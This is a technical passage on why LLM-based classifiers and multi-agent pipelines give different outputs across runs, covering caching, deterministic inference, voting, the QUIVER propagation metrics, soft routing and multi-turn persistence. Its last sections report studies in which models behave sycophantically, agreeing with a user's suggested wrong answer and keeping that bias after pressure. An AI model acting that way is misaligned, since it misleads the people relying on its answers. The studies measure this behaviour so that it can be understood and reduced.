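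Rounding can change a label's probability without changing the label. At temperature zero, the label changes only if another label becomes more probable, so a classifier with a margin of 0.4 keeps its label unless rounding shifts the margin by more than 0.4. At higher temperatures, Fu and colleagues expect rounding to affect the text noticeably, but the random draw affects a single label far more. If rounding raised a label's probability from 0.60 to 0.65 in one of two runs, the chance that the two labels differ would only fall from 48% to 47%.

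Caching, like batching, can change the order of addition. Each new request includes the earlier conversation, so servers often avoid repeating work by storing their intermediate results for the part they have already processed, called the *cached prefix*. The order can differ between computing a long passage all at once and building it up from stored results.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of cached prefixes by sending one request at a time, so that no two could share a batch. The experiment ran 80 multi-turn tool-use tasks at temperature zero. With prefix caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every recorded probability in all ten configurations. Turning it on changed the course of many tasks. For a small Qwen model with 16-bit weights, an average of 37.4% of tasks differed from the uncached version. With weights compressed to four bits, as is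 common on private machines, the figure was 82.5%.

The study also compared the scores of the top two tokens with how often the cache changed the winner. These are the results for the four-bit model:

| Margin between the top two tokens | Tokens examined | Tokens that changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 | 42% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 | 24% |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 | 8% |
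| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 | 0% |

If labels behave like these tokens, a label with a margin of 0.4 would change about 8% of the time, and a clear label with a margin of 5 would almost never change. The risk is lower with 16-bit weights, where the cache typically shifted the margin by about 0.03, compared with 0.16 with four-bit weights.

Responses with different wording often reach the same answer. When the four-bit model solved 500 school maths problems with and without cached prefixes, 45% of its responses differed, but only 12 answers changed between right and wrong. A classifier that reasons before choosing a label may likewise vary often in its reasoning but rarely in its label.

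Cached prefixes can mislead an engineer who tests on a machine with no other users. The first run may start with an empty cache and the second with what the first left there. In one test, rerunning the 80 tasks changed the results of 31 while a second, server-wide cache was active, as it is by default in that software. With the second cache off, the only result that changed was that of the first task, which had originally started from an empty cache. When the experimenters restored the same cache contents before each run, the results repeated exactly. Anyone comparing repeated runs should therefore turn off both caches or reset them before each run.

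When two labels are very nearly tied, the model's choice between them is effectively arbitrary. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, adjusted the internal representation of a prompt until two tokens had almost equal scores. They then changed it by at most about a hundred-millionth in either of two directions and mapped which token won. Neighbouring points on the map had different winners about 16% of the time, and the map broke up into hundreds of separate patches. The experiment shows that a label chosen this close to a tie gives no useful information about the message, but it doesn't show how often real messages come that close, because the researchers created the tie deliberately.

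### What deterministic inference costs

*Deterministic inference* removes the numerical variation by fixing the order of addition, whatever the batch size. It is slower because the server can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

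Later software made deterministic inference faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic mode slows SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, by about 34% on average. In one of its tests, 50 trials of a prompt produced 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

A system may need determinism for only a few calls, such as the classifier's, but in SGLang one such request slows every request in its batch. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that when one request in a batch of eleven needed deterministic output, the batch slowed from 931 tokens a second to 415.

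Their alternative generates tokens in the usual fast way, then checks them by recomputing a fixed number at a time. This also fixes the order of addition. If a token doesn't match, the software discards it and everything after it, and continues from the checked version. Since most tokens match, the same batch of eleven ran at 911 tokens a second. All these methods require control over the server, and Didenko and colleagues note that hosted services don't offer such a guarantee.

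SGLang can make inference deterministic even at temperatures above zero by fixing the random draw with a *seed*, a number from which the software generates its random choices. The same input and seed then always give the same label. But if "complaint" has a probability of 0.6, about 40% of seeds will give "question", and the engineer has no reason to prefer one seed to another.

With deterministic inference at temperature zero, a borderline message gets the same label every time. This is very useful for finding bugs, but the label is still arbitrary, and adding a comma, rewording the classifier's instructions or updating the model could change it. In the running example, every customer who sent that exact message would be on the same path, with a success rate of either 95% or 10%.

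### Voting, abstaining and asking

Another remedy is to ask the classifier several times and take the most common label. If each vote is independent and picks "complaint" with probability 0.6, the probability that "complaint" wins a majority of five is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 \approx 0.68$$

Five calls therefore achieve about as much as halving the temperature, which raises the probability to 0.69 without extra calls. Two runs would still get different labels 43% of the time. Reaching 0.95 would take about 65 votes. Voting works much better for labels that are already fairly stable, since five votes raise a probability of 0.90 to 0.99.

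Voting also fails when the labels vary because the input varies. In the example with two summaries, a majority vote over five labels would pick "billing" almost always after the first summary and about 10% of the time after the second. The overall probability of "billing" would fall from 0.60 to 0.55, closer to an even split.

Votes can be more useful for detecting uncertainty than for settling it. Pinhanez and colleagues propose that a model should decline to answer unless at least nine of ten attempts agree. A label with a probability of 0.6 would pass about 5% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.98 about 98% of the time. With two labels, the system can stop as soon as each has appeared twice, because neither can then reach nine.

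A higher temperature makes the test stricter. For Llama-3-8B-instruct, 73% of the consistent answers were correct at temperature 0.3, compared with 86% at 1.0, but the model gave consistent answers to far fewer questions at 1.0.

Reading the label's probability from a single call takes less compute, if the software provides it and the classifier doesn't reason first. In *Thinking Fast, Anywhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) built a small model that chooses between the branches of a workflow and passes the decision to a larger model when it isn't confident enough. In one version, the small model needed a probability of at least 0.918 to make the decision itself, which corresponds to a margin of about 2.4 between two labels at temperature 1. A message with a margin of 0.4 would go to the larger model.

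In three sets of tasks, including customer service, a version with thresholds adjusted for each set cost 75 to 91% less per task than using the larger model throughout, without reducing the success rate. This is strong evidence that most routine branches don't need a large model, but weaker evidence about truly ambiguous messages, because the larger model may be just as uncertain about those.

When the message doesn't contain enough information, the remaining options are to hand the conversation to a person or to ask the customer. The internet provider's system could ask, "Would you like us to check your payment or test your connection?" The answer would probably give the next label a much larger margin. But asking also changes the task, because the conversation has an extra turn, some customers will leave without answering, and in a test the simulated customer's reply adds variation. Handing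 difficult messages to a person also affects the results, because a success rate that covers only the remaining conversations is measured on easier cases. An engineer who adds either option should count how often the system uses it, and include those conversations when comparing the new system with the old one.

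## How a changed label spreads through the nodes

A changed label can affect the outcome only through the nodes that use it. One node may write a completely different plan because of the new label, while another produces the same output as before. Nilayam and Nayak built the QUIVER framework to measure these effects. To use it, an engineer compares the logs of two runs node by node, records how much each output changed, and checks whether the runs took different paths.

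The framework represents a system as a graph of nodes, with an arrow, or *edge*, from each node to every node that reads its output. In the internet provider's system, edges run from the classifier to the planner, from the planner to the retrieval step, and from the retrieval step to the writer.

### The distance between two outputs

If a node's output is a category, the distance between two outputs is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. For two sets $A$ and $B$, such as two sets of retrieved documents, the distance is $1 - |A \cap B|/|A \cup B|$, the share of all the items that appear in only one set. For free text, software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the angle between the two lists. When the output $x$ of node $i$ has several fields, the distance is a weighted average over the fields:

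$$d_i(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, d_i^{(k)}\big(x^{(k)}, y^{(k)}\big), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Suppose the provider's classifier outputs a label and the customer's tone, with equal weights. If two runs have different labels but the same tone, the classifier's distance is 0.5. The planner outputs an action and a set of documents to fetch. In one run, the action is to check the payment, and the documents are the refund rules and the price list. In the other, the action is to test the line, and the documents are the router guide and the price list. The actions differ, so their distance is 1. The runs share one of three documents, so the distance between the sets is 0.67. The planner's distance is the average, 0.83.

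The engineer chooses the weights. Nilayam and Nayak suggest giving double weight to fields that code uses to choose a path and no weight to fields that only engineers read. In their own tests, they weighted all fields equally.

### Amplifiers and absorbers

For an edge from node $i$ to node $j$, the *edge sensitivity* is the average ratio of the change in $j$'s output to the change in $i$'s:

$$\sigma_{ij} = E\left[\frac{d_j}{d_i}\right]$$

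The average includes only pairs of runs in which node $i$'s output changed. An edge with sensitivity above 1 is an *amplifier*, and one with sensitivity below 1 is an *absorber*.

A second measure, *occurrence-lift*, ignores the size of the change. It is the increase in the probability that $j$'s output changes when $i$'s output has changed. If $C_i$ stands for a change in node $i$'s output between two runs, and $C_j$ for a change in node $j$'s, then

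$$\lambda_{ij} = P(C_j \mid C_i) - P(C_j \mid \text{not } C_i)$$

The subtraction is necessary because an LLM's output often changes even when its input stays the same.

Suppose the engineer compares ten pairs of runs and finds different labels in four. One of the four is the pair above, with a ratio of 0.83/0.5 = 1.67. In two others, the planner kept its action but fetched one document more, four instead of three. That is a distance of 0.125 and a ratio of 0.25. In the last pair, the planner's output didn't change at all. The edge sensitivity is

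$$\sigma = \frac{1.67 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0}{4} = 0.54$$

On average, this edge absorbs changes, even though one in four changed labels switched the run to the other path. The planner's output changed in three of the four pairs with different labels. If it also changed in three of the six pairs with the same label, the occurrence-lift is $0.75 - 0.50 = 0.25$.

### Changes of path

Because averages can hide a change of path, QUIVER has separate measures for whole runs. The divergence between two runs has three components:

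$$D = (D_{\text{iter}},\ D_{\text{shape}},\ D_{\text{output}})$$

$D_{\text{iter}}$ adds up the differences in how many times each node ran. $D_{\text{shape}}$ counts the rounds of a loop in which the runs took different actions. In a system without a loop, it shows whether the runs took different branches. $D_{\text{output}}$ is a weighted sum of the distances at all the nodes.

In the example pair, one run checked the payment and the other tested the line, so $D_{\text{shape}}$ is 1. If the line test also needed a second retrieval, $D_{\text{iter}}$ is 1. If the retrieved documents differed by 0.67 and the final replies by 0.40, $D_{\text{output}}$ with equal weights is $(0.5 + 0.83 + 0.67 + 0.40)/4 = 0.6$.

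The *bifurcation threshold* of a node is the smallest change in its output that occurs together with a change of path:

$$\beta_{\text{shape}}(i) = \inf\{d_i : D_{\text{shape}} > 0\}$$

The classifier's threshold is 0.5 if the path changed in the example pair and in none of the other nine, but 0 if the path also changed in a pair with identical classifier outputs. A threshold of 0 therefore doesn't prove that a node is extremely sensitive, because another node may have changed the path.

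### Three systems run repeatedly

Nilayam and Nayak applied the framework to two commercial assistants at the software company ServiceNow. In System P, three nodes first read the user's message in parallel. One rewrites it as a search query, another labels the turn, and the third checks whether the conversation already contains enough information. After retrieval, a planner runs for up to five rounds, and a composer writes the reply. In System Q, a fast LLM and a slow one read the message, and the system then takes either a short path or a longer one through search and ranking.

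The third system was a public question-answering chain with no branches. It writes a query, retrieves documents, writes a second query, retrieves again, and then answers. All three systems ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed.

| System | Pairs of runs with the same input | Path changed | Number of calls changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 1,500 | 12.9% | 3.3% |
| System Q | 24,693 | 25.1% | 23.7% |
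| Public chain | 1,500 | 0% | 0% |

The public chain had only one possible path, so its zeros confirm that the measure works. Its outputs still varied, and a change in its first query roughly tripled in size by the second query. The step from the last retrieval to the answer then reduced changes to about 28% of their size.

The rates for P and Q are hard to compare. System P's pairs come from 500 inputs with three runs each, so every input counts equally. System Q's pairs come from 1,497 runs of 209 messages in real traffic, where some messages appeared much more often than others. Ten runs of one message make 45 pairs, but a hundred runs make 4,950. System Q's 25.1% rate therefore mostly reflects the most common messages.

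Neither rate is a flip rate, because Nilayam and Nayak didn't grade whether the users got what they needed. Runs can take different paths to the same result. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) compared repeated runs of LLM agents that place medical orders. Runs that placed different orders had always taken different paths, but agents using a Qwen model sometimes took different paths to the same orders.

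### How much the label node contributed

In System P, the node that labels the turn was fairly stable. Its output differed in 109 of the 1,500 pairs (7%), while the planner's differed in 943 (63%). The occurrence-lift from the label node to the planner was only 0.041. These figures imply that the planner's output changed in about 67% of pairs where the label changed and about 63% of pairs where it did not. With only 109 pairs in the first group, chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

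Occurrence-lift counts any change in the planner's output, including a reworded task description, and such changes were common whatever the label. A label could therefore redirect many runs without making the planner's output change more often, so a low occurrence-lift doesn't show that labels rarely change the path.

Changed labels can't account for every change of path. The path changed in about 194 pairs, and even if every changed label had come with a change of path, the label node's output was identical in at least 85 of those pairs (44%). Stabilizing the labels would not prevent those changes. Differences in free text can also redirect a run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of a coding agent at temperature zero that wrote the same first 93 tokens of reasoning and then diverged, and it reports that such differences can grow into fundamentally different strategies.

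The edge from the label node to the planner had a sensitivity of 0.86, but the median ratio was only 0.33. Part of the 0.86 may also come from the planner's own variation, because the ratio, unlike occurrence-lift, doesn't subtract changes that would have happened anyway.

Other edges had the same lopsided pattern. The edge from the planner to the composer had a mean of 1.07 and a median of 0.54, and the edge from the rewritten query to retrieval had a mean of 1.13 and a median of 0.65. Hardly any pairs on these two edges were near the mean, because most absorbed the change while 12 to 23% amplified it by more than half, in some cases about sevenfold.

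Very high sensitivities also need careful interpretation. In System Q, the edge from the fast LLM to the reranker, which sorts the search results, had a sensitivity of 9.0. But the fast LLM's output changed by 0.18 on average and the reranker's by 0.54, only three times as much. Nine times 0.18 would exceed the largest possible distance between two ranked lists. The 9.0 must come largely from pairs in which the fast LLM's output barely changed, because dividing by a very small change gives a very large ratio.

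The reranker varied more than any other node, but its changes had little effect on the reply, with a sensitivity of 0.34. So the team tried removing it, and Nilayam and Nayak report that the replies became better and more consistent.

### Forcing a change

Nilayam and Nayak also deliberately changed one node's output and reran System P from that point, because repeated runs can't show what caused a change of path. They used 115 messages for which the planner had nearly chosen a different action.

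| Forced change | Path changed | Route to the new path |
|---|---|---|
| A differently written search query | 37.5% | Retrieval returns other documents, and one category in the plan flips |
| A different turn-type label | 36.5% | The planner reads the label and writes a different plan |
| Web-search flag set to "certain" | 75.9% | The flag switches on a web-search node |
| Context marked as sufficient | 63.4% | The system skips retrieval |

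The last rate covers only the 262 pairs in which the forced value differed from the original one.

The first two changes had almost the same effect on the path, but in different ways. When the new query changed the path, the difference first grew at retrieval. In the borderline cases, a change of about 0.225 in the query became one of about 0.367 in the retrieved documents. The planner then produced nearly the same output as before, with a distance of about 0.01, except that one category had flipped, and that category decided what the system did next.

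The turn-type label skipped retrieval and went into the planner's prompt. When the path changed, the planner's output changed by about 0.27 and the composer's by about 0.53. An engineer who set an alarm for large changes in the plan would catch the label's effect but miss the query's. Logging the planner's category as a separate field would show both effects.

Testing the label node alone wouldn't reveal the risk. In ordinary runs, its output was closer to the expected answers than any other node's, with an average distance of 0.047.

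### What the forced changes can't show

The 36.5% figure comes from forcing a different label on messages chosen for being borderline, so it does not measure the share of real conversations in which the turn-type label changes the path. In ordinary repeated runs, the label node's output changed in only 7% of pairs.

Nilayam and Nayak also say that the rate nearly tripled, from 12.9% in ordinary runs to 37.5% after a rewritten query, and that this confirms a causal effect. But the 12.9% comes from all 500 inputs and the 37.5% from the 115 borderline messages, which would probably have changed paths more often even without a rewritten query. The paper gives no rate for undisturbed reruns of those messages. If it were 30%, the new query would have added only 7.5 percentage points. The traced routes make some causal effect very plausible, but its size is unknown.

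The paper puts the query's bifurcation threshold, the smallest query change that leads to a new path, at about 0.25 and reports no change of path below it. But in the borderline cases just described, a query change of about 0.225 led to a new path, so the threshold can't be higher than that. The paper does call 0.25 an upper bound, because the forced queries differed from the originals by about 0.70 to 0.75 on average and few differed by less than 0.4. The true value could be much lower.

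The planner's figures conflict in the same way. In ordinary runs its threshold was 0.102, but in the borderline cases a change of about 0.01 was enough. The 0.01 figure is also puzzling because the paper's example planner has five output fields, so with equal weights one flipped category would give a distance of at least 0.2. The reported distance probably leaves out the flipped field or gives it very little weight.

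More data would also tend to lower any such threshold, since each extra pair could reveal a smaller change that altered the path. An engineer shouldn't treat the threshold as a safe limit for prompt changes.

### Labels as context and labels as switches

Nilayam and Nayak tested the web-search flag and the turn-type label, which come from the same node, on the same messages. The flag is a switch in the code, while the turn type is only context for the planner. Changing the flag changed the path about twice as often as changing the turn type. The planner can depart from the turn-type label when the customer's words contradict it, though the 36.5% suggests that it often doesn't.

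How closely a run should follow a label depends on how reliable the label is. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this with an agent that carried out the steps of a project as a user asked for them. The user asked out of order, cancelled some steps and mentioned finished ones again. The agent had to know which steps were done, blocked or cancelled. With a large Qwen model that didn't reason before each turn, the success rate depended on how the agent received this information:

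| How the agent learned the state of the project | Success rate |
|---|---|
| From the conversation alone | 38% |
| From an accurate checklist in its prompt | 55% |
| From an instruction on each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| From the same instruction, plus software that refused forbidden steps | 98% |

In one case, the agent repeated a step that the checklist had marked as done when the user mentioned it again. Strict control helped here because the state was nearly always right. A separate model call matched each request to a step and agreed with the script at least 99.7% of the time.

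On another benchmark, the agent had to judge from free text whether an action was due. Enforcing that judgement made a smaller Qwen model do worse than with the conversation alone. An ambiguous customer message is closer to this second case. The provider's system could safely enforce a fact such as "the refund has already gone out", but it should let the planner revise the label "fault".

### Designs that absorb a changed label

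A node absorbs a difference completely if it never uses the part that changed. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, give this idea a formal definition. Let $\pi(y)$ be the properties of an output $y$ that later steps use. Two outputs are equivalent for the process if

$$y \equiv y' \iff \pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

If the provider's planner starts with the same account check for "complaint" and "billing", changing one label to the other has no effect at that step. Merging labels that lead to the same treatment therefore removes some instability without any drawback.

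Mandl and colleagues also propose an exit check, a fixed rule that a result must satisfy before the rest of the process can use it. Such a check stops malformed or forbidden results, but it can't choose between two acceptable ones. "Billing" and "fault" are both valid labels, so both would pass. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that different runs may produce different admissible results.

Checks can also make a system look more stable than it has become. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, ran two agents 100 times on each of two tasks and measured how many runs matched the most common log exactly. Fixing the order of the steps and allowing one tool per step improved the match in one of the four agent-task combinations and worsened it in two. Requiring the plan to follow a fixed format raised the match from 38–93% to 98–100%. But the tool calls and results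 had already been nearly identical. Most of the earlier variation was in the wording of the plans, which the new software replaced with a standard version in the log.

A system can also absorb a change if its different paths lead to similar replies. In System P, small changes in the planner's output sometimes led to completely different replies. The team added a mixed form of reply for borderline cases and adjusted the planner's prompt to choose it more often. Nilayam and Nayak report fewer drastic differences between runs but give no figures. For the provider, a mixed reply could both confirm the payment and offer a line test.

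### Designs that magnify it

A wrong label does more damage when many nodes depend on it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted factual errors into six kinds of multi-agent system that answered questions from Wikipedia. When all the agents that read the shared input received the same error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. A wrong label is a different kind of error, but these results are a reason not to copy the label into every node's prompt. If some nodes receive only the customer's words, their output may show that the label doesn't fit.

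Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far errors would spread. They measured how each agent responded to errors in its input, then combined these responses along the connections between agents. The predictions ranked the test conditions fairly well, with a mean correlation of 0.84, against 0.47 for a method that ignored the connections. But the calculation assumes a known sequence of calls, so it can't predict when a label will change that sequence.

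Passing on only a label also discards information. If the provider's planner receives only the word "fault", it can't take into account that "billing" was almost as likely. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studies a chain in which each agent receives only the previous agent's text, with no confidence score or source documents. The estimated probability that a false statement goes uncorrected rises from 24.6% at the first handover to 89.3% at the last.

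### Hard and soft routing

A system that picks the most probable label and follows only that branch uses *hard routing*. With *soft routing*, it keeps several possible labels and weighs what each would lead to. The idea is older than LLMs. *Solving the problem of cascading errors*, a 2006 paper on language-analysis software, attributes error propagation to pipelines that pass on only the best answer at each stage, and proposes sampling from the possible labels instead.

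*Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013) applies similar reasoning to conversations. Its dialogue manager keeps a probability for each thing the user might have meant and updates it after every turn. Suppose the provider's system starts with 60% for "billing" and 40% for "fault", and the customer then mentions a red light on the router, which is four times as likely under "fault" as under "billing". The weights become $0.6 \times 1$ and $0.4 \times 4$, so "fault" rises to 73%. Under hard routing, the system might already have been working through the refund rules because "billing" was more likely at first.

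Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, compares the two kinds of routing for a classifier that first chooses a broad category and then a specific label within it. If $u(k)$ is the probability of category $k$ and $v_k(c)$ is the probability of label $c$ within that category, soft routing chooses the label with the highest product:

$$q(c) = u(k)\, v_k(c)$$

In Joy's example, the two categories have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the best label in each has a probability within its category of 0.51 and 0.90, respectively. Hard routing picks the first category and then its best label, which has a joint probability of $0.55 \times 0.51 = 0.2805$. Soft routing picks the best label in the second category, which has a higher joint probability of $0.45 \times 0.90 = 0.405$.

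Soft routing moves the tipping point but doesn't remove it. In this example, hard routing switches when the first category's probability crosses 0.5, and soft routing switches when it crosses about 0.64. Under soft routing, a small change in probability can therefore cause a switch for a message near 0.64 but not for one near 0.5.

Joy tested two classification systems on three sets of short texts. Soft routing was more accurate than hard routing in all six combinations, by 0.1 to 10.5 percentage points. On 1,000 requests to a digital assistant, the stronger system, Jev, scored 64.6% with hard routing and 68.1% with soft routing. Of the 354 errors with hard routing, 317 came from choosing the wrong category, which made the right label unreachable. Only 37 occurred after the right category was chosen.

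But Jev scored 91.0% when it chose directly among all 150 specific labels, so using the broad category reduced its accuracy far more than the type of routing did. The broad category helped the weaker system, Laya, which scored 23.1% when choosing directly, 33.9% with hard routing and 44.4% with soft routing. These results are a reason to test whether a system needs the early label before building a more elaborate way to use it.

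Soft routing takes more computation because the system has to work through several branches. The extra computation may be worthwhile only for borderline messages. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) analyses routing inside a single language model, where a small network sends each input to specialized parts. There, soft and hard routing differ substantially only for inputs near the boundary between parts. By analogy, the provider's system could follow one branch when the margin is large and explore both when it is small.

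The system can follow both branches only for steps that change nothing outside it. It can safely fetch both the refund rules and the router guide, and the planner can then use both to choose a branch. Reversing a charge changes something outside the system, so the system has to choose a branch before it takes that step.

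## What keeps a conversation in the outcome it has entered

A changed label can do lasting harm because each turn leaves behind text or data that later turns use. Suppose the internet provider's classifier labels the first message "fault" and the system asks about the lights on the router. The customer answers "Red" without mentioning the payment. "Fault" now fits better than "billing", even if the first choice between them was almost arbitrary.

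### How one turn affects the next

A label can affect later turns through the system's own records as well as through the customer's reply. The planner and the writer may read the whole transcript, including the system's question about the lights. The system may also store the label in a field such as "current issue" and show it to the classifier on the next turn. A summary can have an even longer effect. If it omits the remark about the payment, later nodes that read only the summary can't recover it.

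A model's earlier answers can affect its later ones even when nobody asks it to be consistent. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) asked 22 open-weight models pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, once as Yes and once as No, and measured how the probability of the second answer changed. The two conversations differed in only one token, so that token must have caused the change.

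An earlier answer can also make the opposite answer more likely. Armstrong found a pattern in each model's internal state that separates an earlier Yes from an earlier No. Pushing that state toward Yes moved the second answer toward No for 14 to 49% of questions in three instruction-tuned models, and for 96% in a fourth. A system in which each label makes the opposite label more likely would switch back and forth, so an engineer can't assume that feedback keeps a conversation in the outcome it has entered.

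### A two-state model

A *Markov chain* is a simple way to describe persistence. It assumes that the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose a conversation on the refund track stays there on the next turn with probability 0.95, and one on the router track stays with probability 0.90. With the refund track first, the transition probabilities are

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.10 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}$$

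The first row contains the probabilities of staying on the refund track and leaving it, and the second row those of leaving the router track and staying on it. In the long run, two-thirds of conversations are on the refund track, because $0.10/(0.05+0.10) = 2/3$. If $p_t$ is the probability of being on the refund track after $t$ turns, then

$$p_t = \tfrac{2}{3} + \lambda^t\left(p_0 - \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.95 + 0.90 - 1 = 0.85$$

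$\lambda$ is the second eigenvalue of the matrix (the first is always 1). Each turn multiplies the difference between the two starting tracks, measured as the probability of being on the refund track, by $\lambda$. After ten turns, a conversation that started on the refund track is on it with probability 0.73, including cases where it left and returned. One that started on the router track is on the refund track with probability 0.54. The difference has shrunk from 100 percentage points to about 20, since $0.85^{10} \approx 0.197$.

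After four turns, 52 points of the difference remain, so the first label could look decisive in a short support conversation. After thirty turns, less than one point remains. This chain is persistent but not strictly bistable, because the effect of the starting state eventually fades. A strictly bistable system with a little randomness would have staying probabilities very close to 1. If both were 0.999, 98% of the difference would remain after ten turns.

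An engineer can easily overestimate $\lambda$ by pooling different kinds of cases. Suppose half the cases are labeled "billing" on 80% of turns and the other half on 20%, and within each case every turn's label is independent of the last, so there is no feedback. In the pooled data, "billing" and "fault" each still follow themselves 68% of the time, which gives $\lambda = 0.36$. The previous label predicts the next one only because it indicates which kind of case it is.

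### How much persistence researchers have measured

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, fitted this kind of chain to conversations with three open models, from the Qwen, GPT-OSS and Llama families. They used six datasets to study false answers, refusals, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with an answer the user suggests. For each model and dataset, they generated 100 conversations of 20 turns, always choosing the most probable next token. They ordered the questions so that consecutive ones were similar, then recorded whether each reply showed the behaviour being studied.

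Their measure is the sum of the two staying probabilities, which equals $1+\lambda$. The sum would be 1 if the previous turn made no difference, and it averaged 1.31. The table converts their results to $\lambda$. The last column comes from a stricter test, run only on Llama, that compared replies to the same question after a turn with the behaviour and after a turn without it.

| Behaviour and dataset | $\lambda$, average of three models | $\lambda$, same question, Llama only |
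|---|---|---|
| False answers, Natural Questions | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Even refusal, the most persistent behaviour, has a $\lambda$ far below the 0.85 in the example. At $\lambda = 0.58$, only about 7% of an initial difference remains after five turns, and at $\lambda = 0.12$ hardly any remains after two.

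The last column suggests that much of the apparent persistence of refusal comes from the order of the questions. A model may refuse two neighbouring requests about making weapons without the first refusal influencing the second. The columns aren't fully comparable, because they cover different models and the stricter test kept only questions that had followed both kinds of turn. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the effect of history mostly disappeared. They conclude that the effect depends on a coherent topic, but shuffling also separates similar questions, so the result can't show which explanation is right.

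Other results suggest that earlier behaviour has some real influence, which may last longer than the one-step model predicts. Behaviour two or three turns back still made a small difference when the more recent turns were the same, so a long run of refusals has a stronger effect than a single one. Simhi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on false answers and sycophancy, and found $\lambda$ values from about zero to 0.40.

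No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for the track of a customer-service conversation. Its persistence could be higher than in these tests, because a real customer responds to what the system has just asked, while the test questions came from a fixed list.

### Conversations that go wrong and stay wrong

An earlier study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), found that models recover poorly from a bad start. The researchers split each of 600 complete instructions for tasks such as coding and maths into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later says how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

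Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each setting. On average, they scored 39% lower when the information arrived piece by piece. Most of the change was in reliability. Scores on good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) grew by 112%, to about 50 points out of 100, so the same instruction could end very well or very badly.

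Answers to four of the six tasks were either right or wrong. On those tasks, an instruction's gap is close to 100 points if at least two of its ten runs succeed and at least two fail, and close to zero otherwise. An average gap of 50 points is therefore better understood as many instructions having mixed results than as every instruction having a gap near 50.

Laban and colleagues attribute the effect partly to models answering too early. A model fills in missing details with assumptions, proposes a full solution and then relies on that solution when the real details arrive. Setting the temperature to zero for both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points, compared with 3 to 7 points when two OpenAI models got the whole instruction at once.

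Earlier turns lowered scores even when the last message contained all the information. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces as a list in a single message, but 76.6 when it received them one at a time and then got the same list at the end. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 84.4 and 66.5 in the same two conditions. In the second condition, both models also had the earlier conversation, including their own failed attempts.

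The follow-up, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* by Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), studied simulated users who change what they want. The user could add details, correct an earlier detail or switch to a related task. After six such changes, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths problems. The drop was much smaller on real software repairs, from 86% to 80%.

Switching tasks lowered scores the most. Two switches lowered GPT 5.5's maths score to 87.5%, while two corrections lowered it only to 97.0%. On database queries, the model scored 65% after two switches. Restating the user's full current request on every turn raised this to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when it got the request in a single message. The provider's customers may also switch tasks, for example by starting with a bill and then mentioning a broken connection. But Tack and colleagues measured accuracy,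 not differences between repeated runs, so a lower score doesn't show that the same conversation would sometimes have gone well.

### Restarting, and what it costs

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compared several ways of removing the old conversation, the obvious remedy if that conversation causes the harm. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it. The experiment tested seven open models on two sets of 500 questions, giving fourteen combinations of model and question set. A combination counted as recovered only if the model's accuracy and answer probabilities were, on average, nearly the same as without the pressure.

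| What happened after the pressure | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
| The user or the system asked the model to ignore it, or the model checked its own answer | 2 or 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| A rebuilt description of the task replaced the conversation | 12 of 14 |
| The system deleted the turns that contained the pressure | 14 of 14 |

The last result is almost guaranteed, because deleting the pressure makes the input nearly the same as in the comparison without pressure. The contrast with the first row is more informative, because telling a model to ignore text leaves that text in its input, where it can still affect the answer. Shnaidman calls the leftover effect "sycophancy hysteresis", but it is a bias toward one wrong answer, and the experiment doesn't test for two stable states.

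Good evidence can also correct a conversation without a restart. When Shnaidman kept the whole conversation but added trusted information about the right answer, average accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. For the provider, a line test that finds no fault might therefore return a conversation to the refund track more effectively than an instruction to reconsider.

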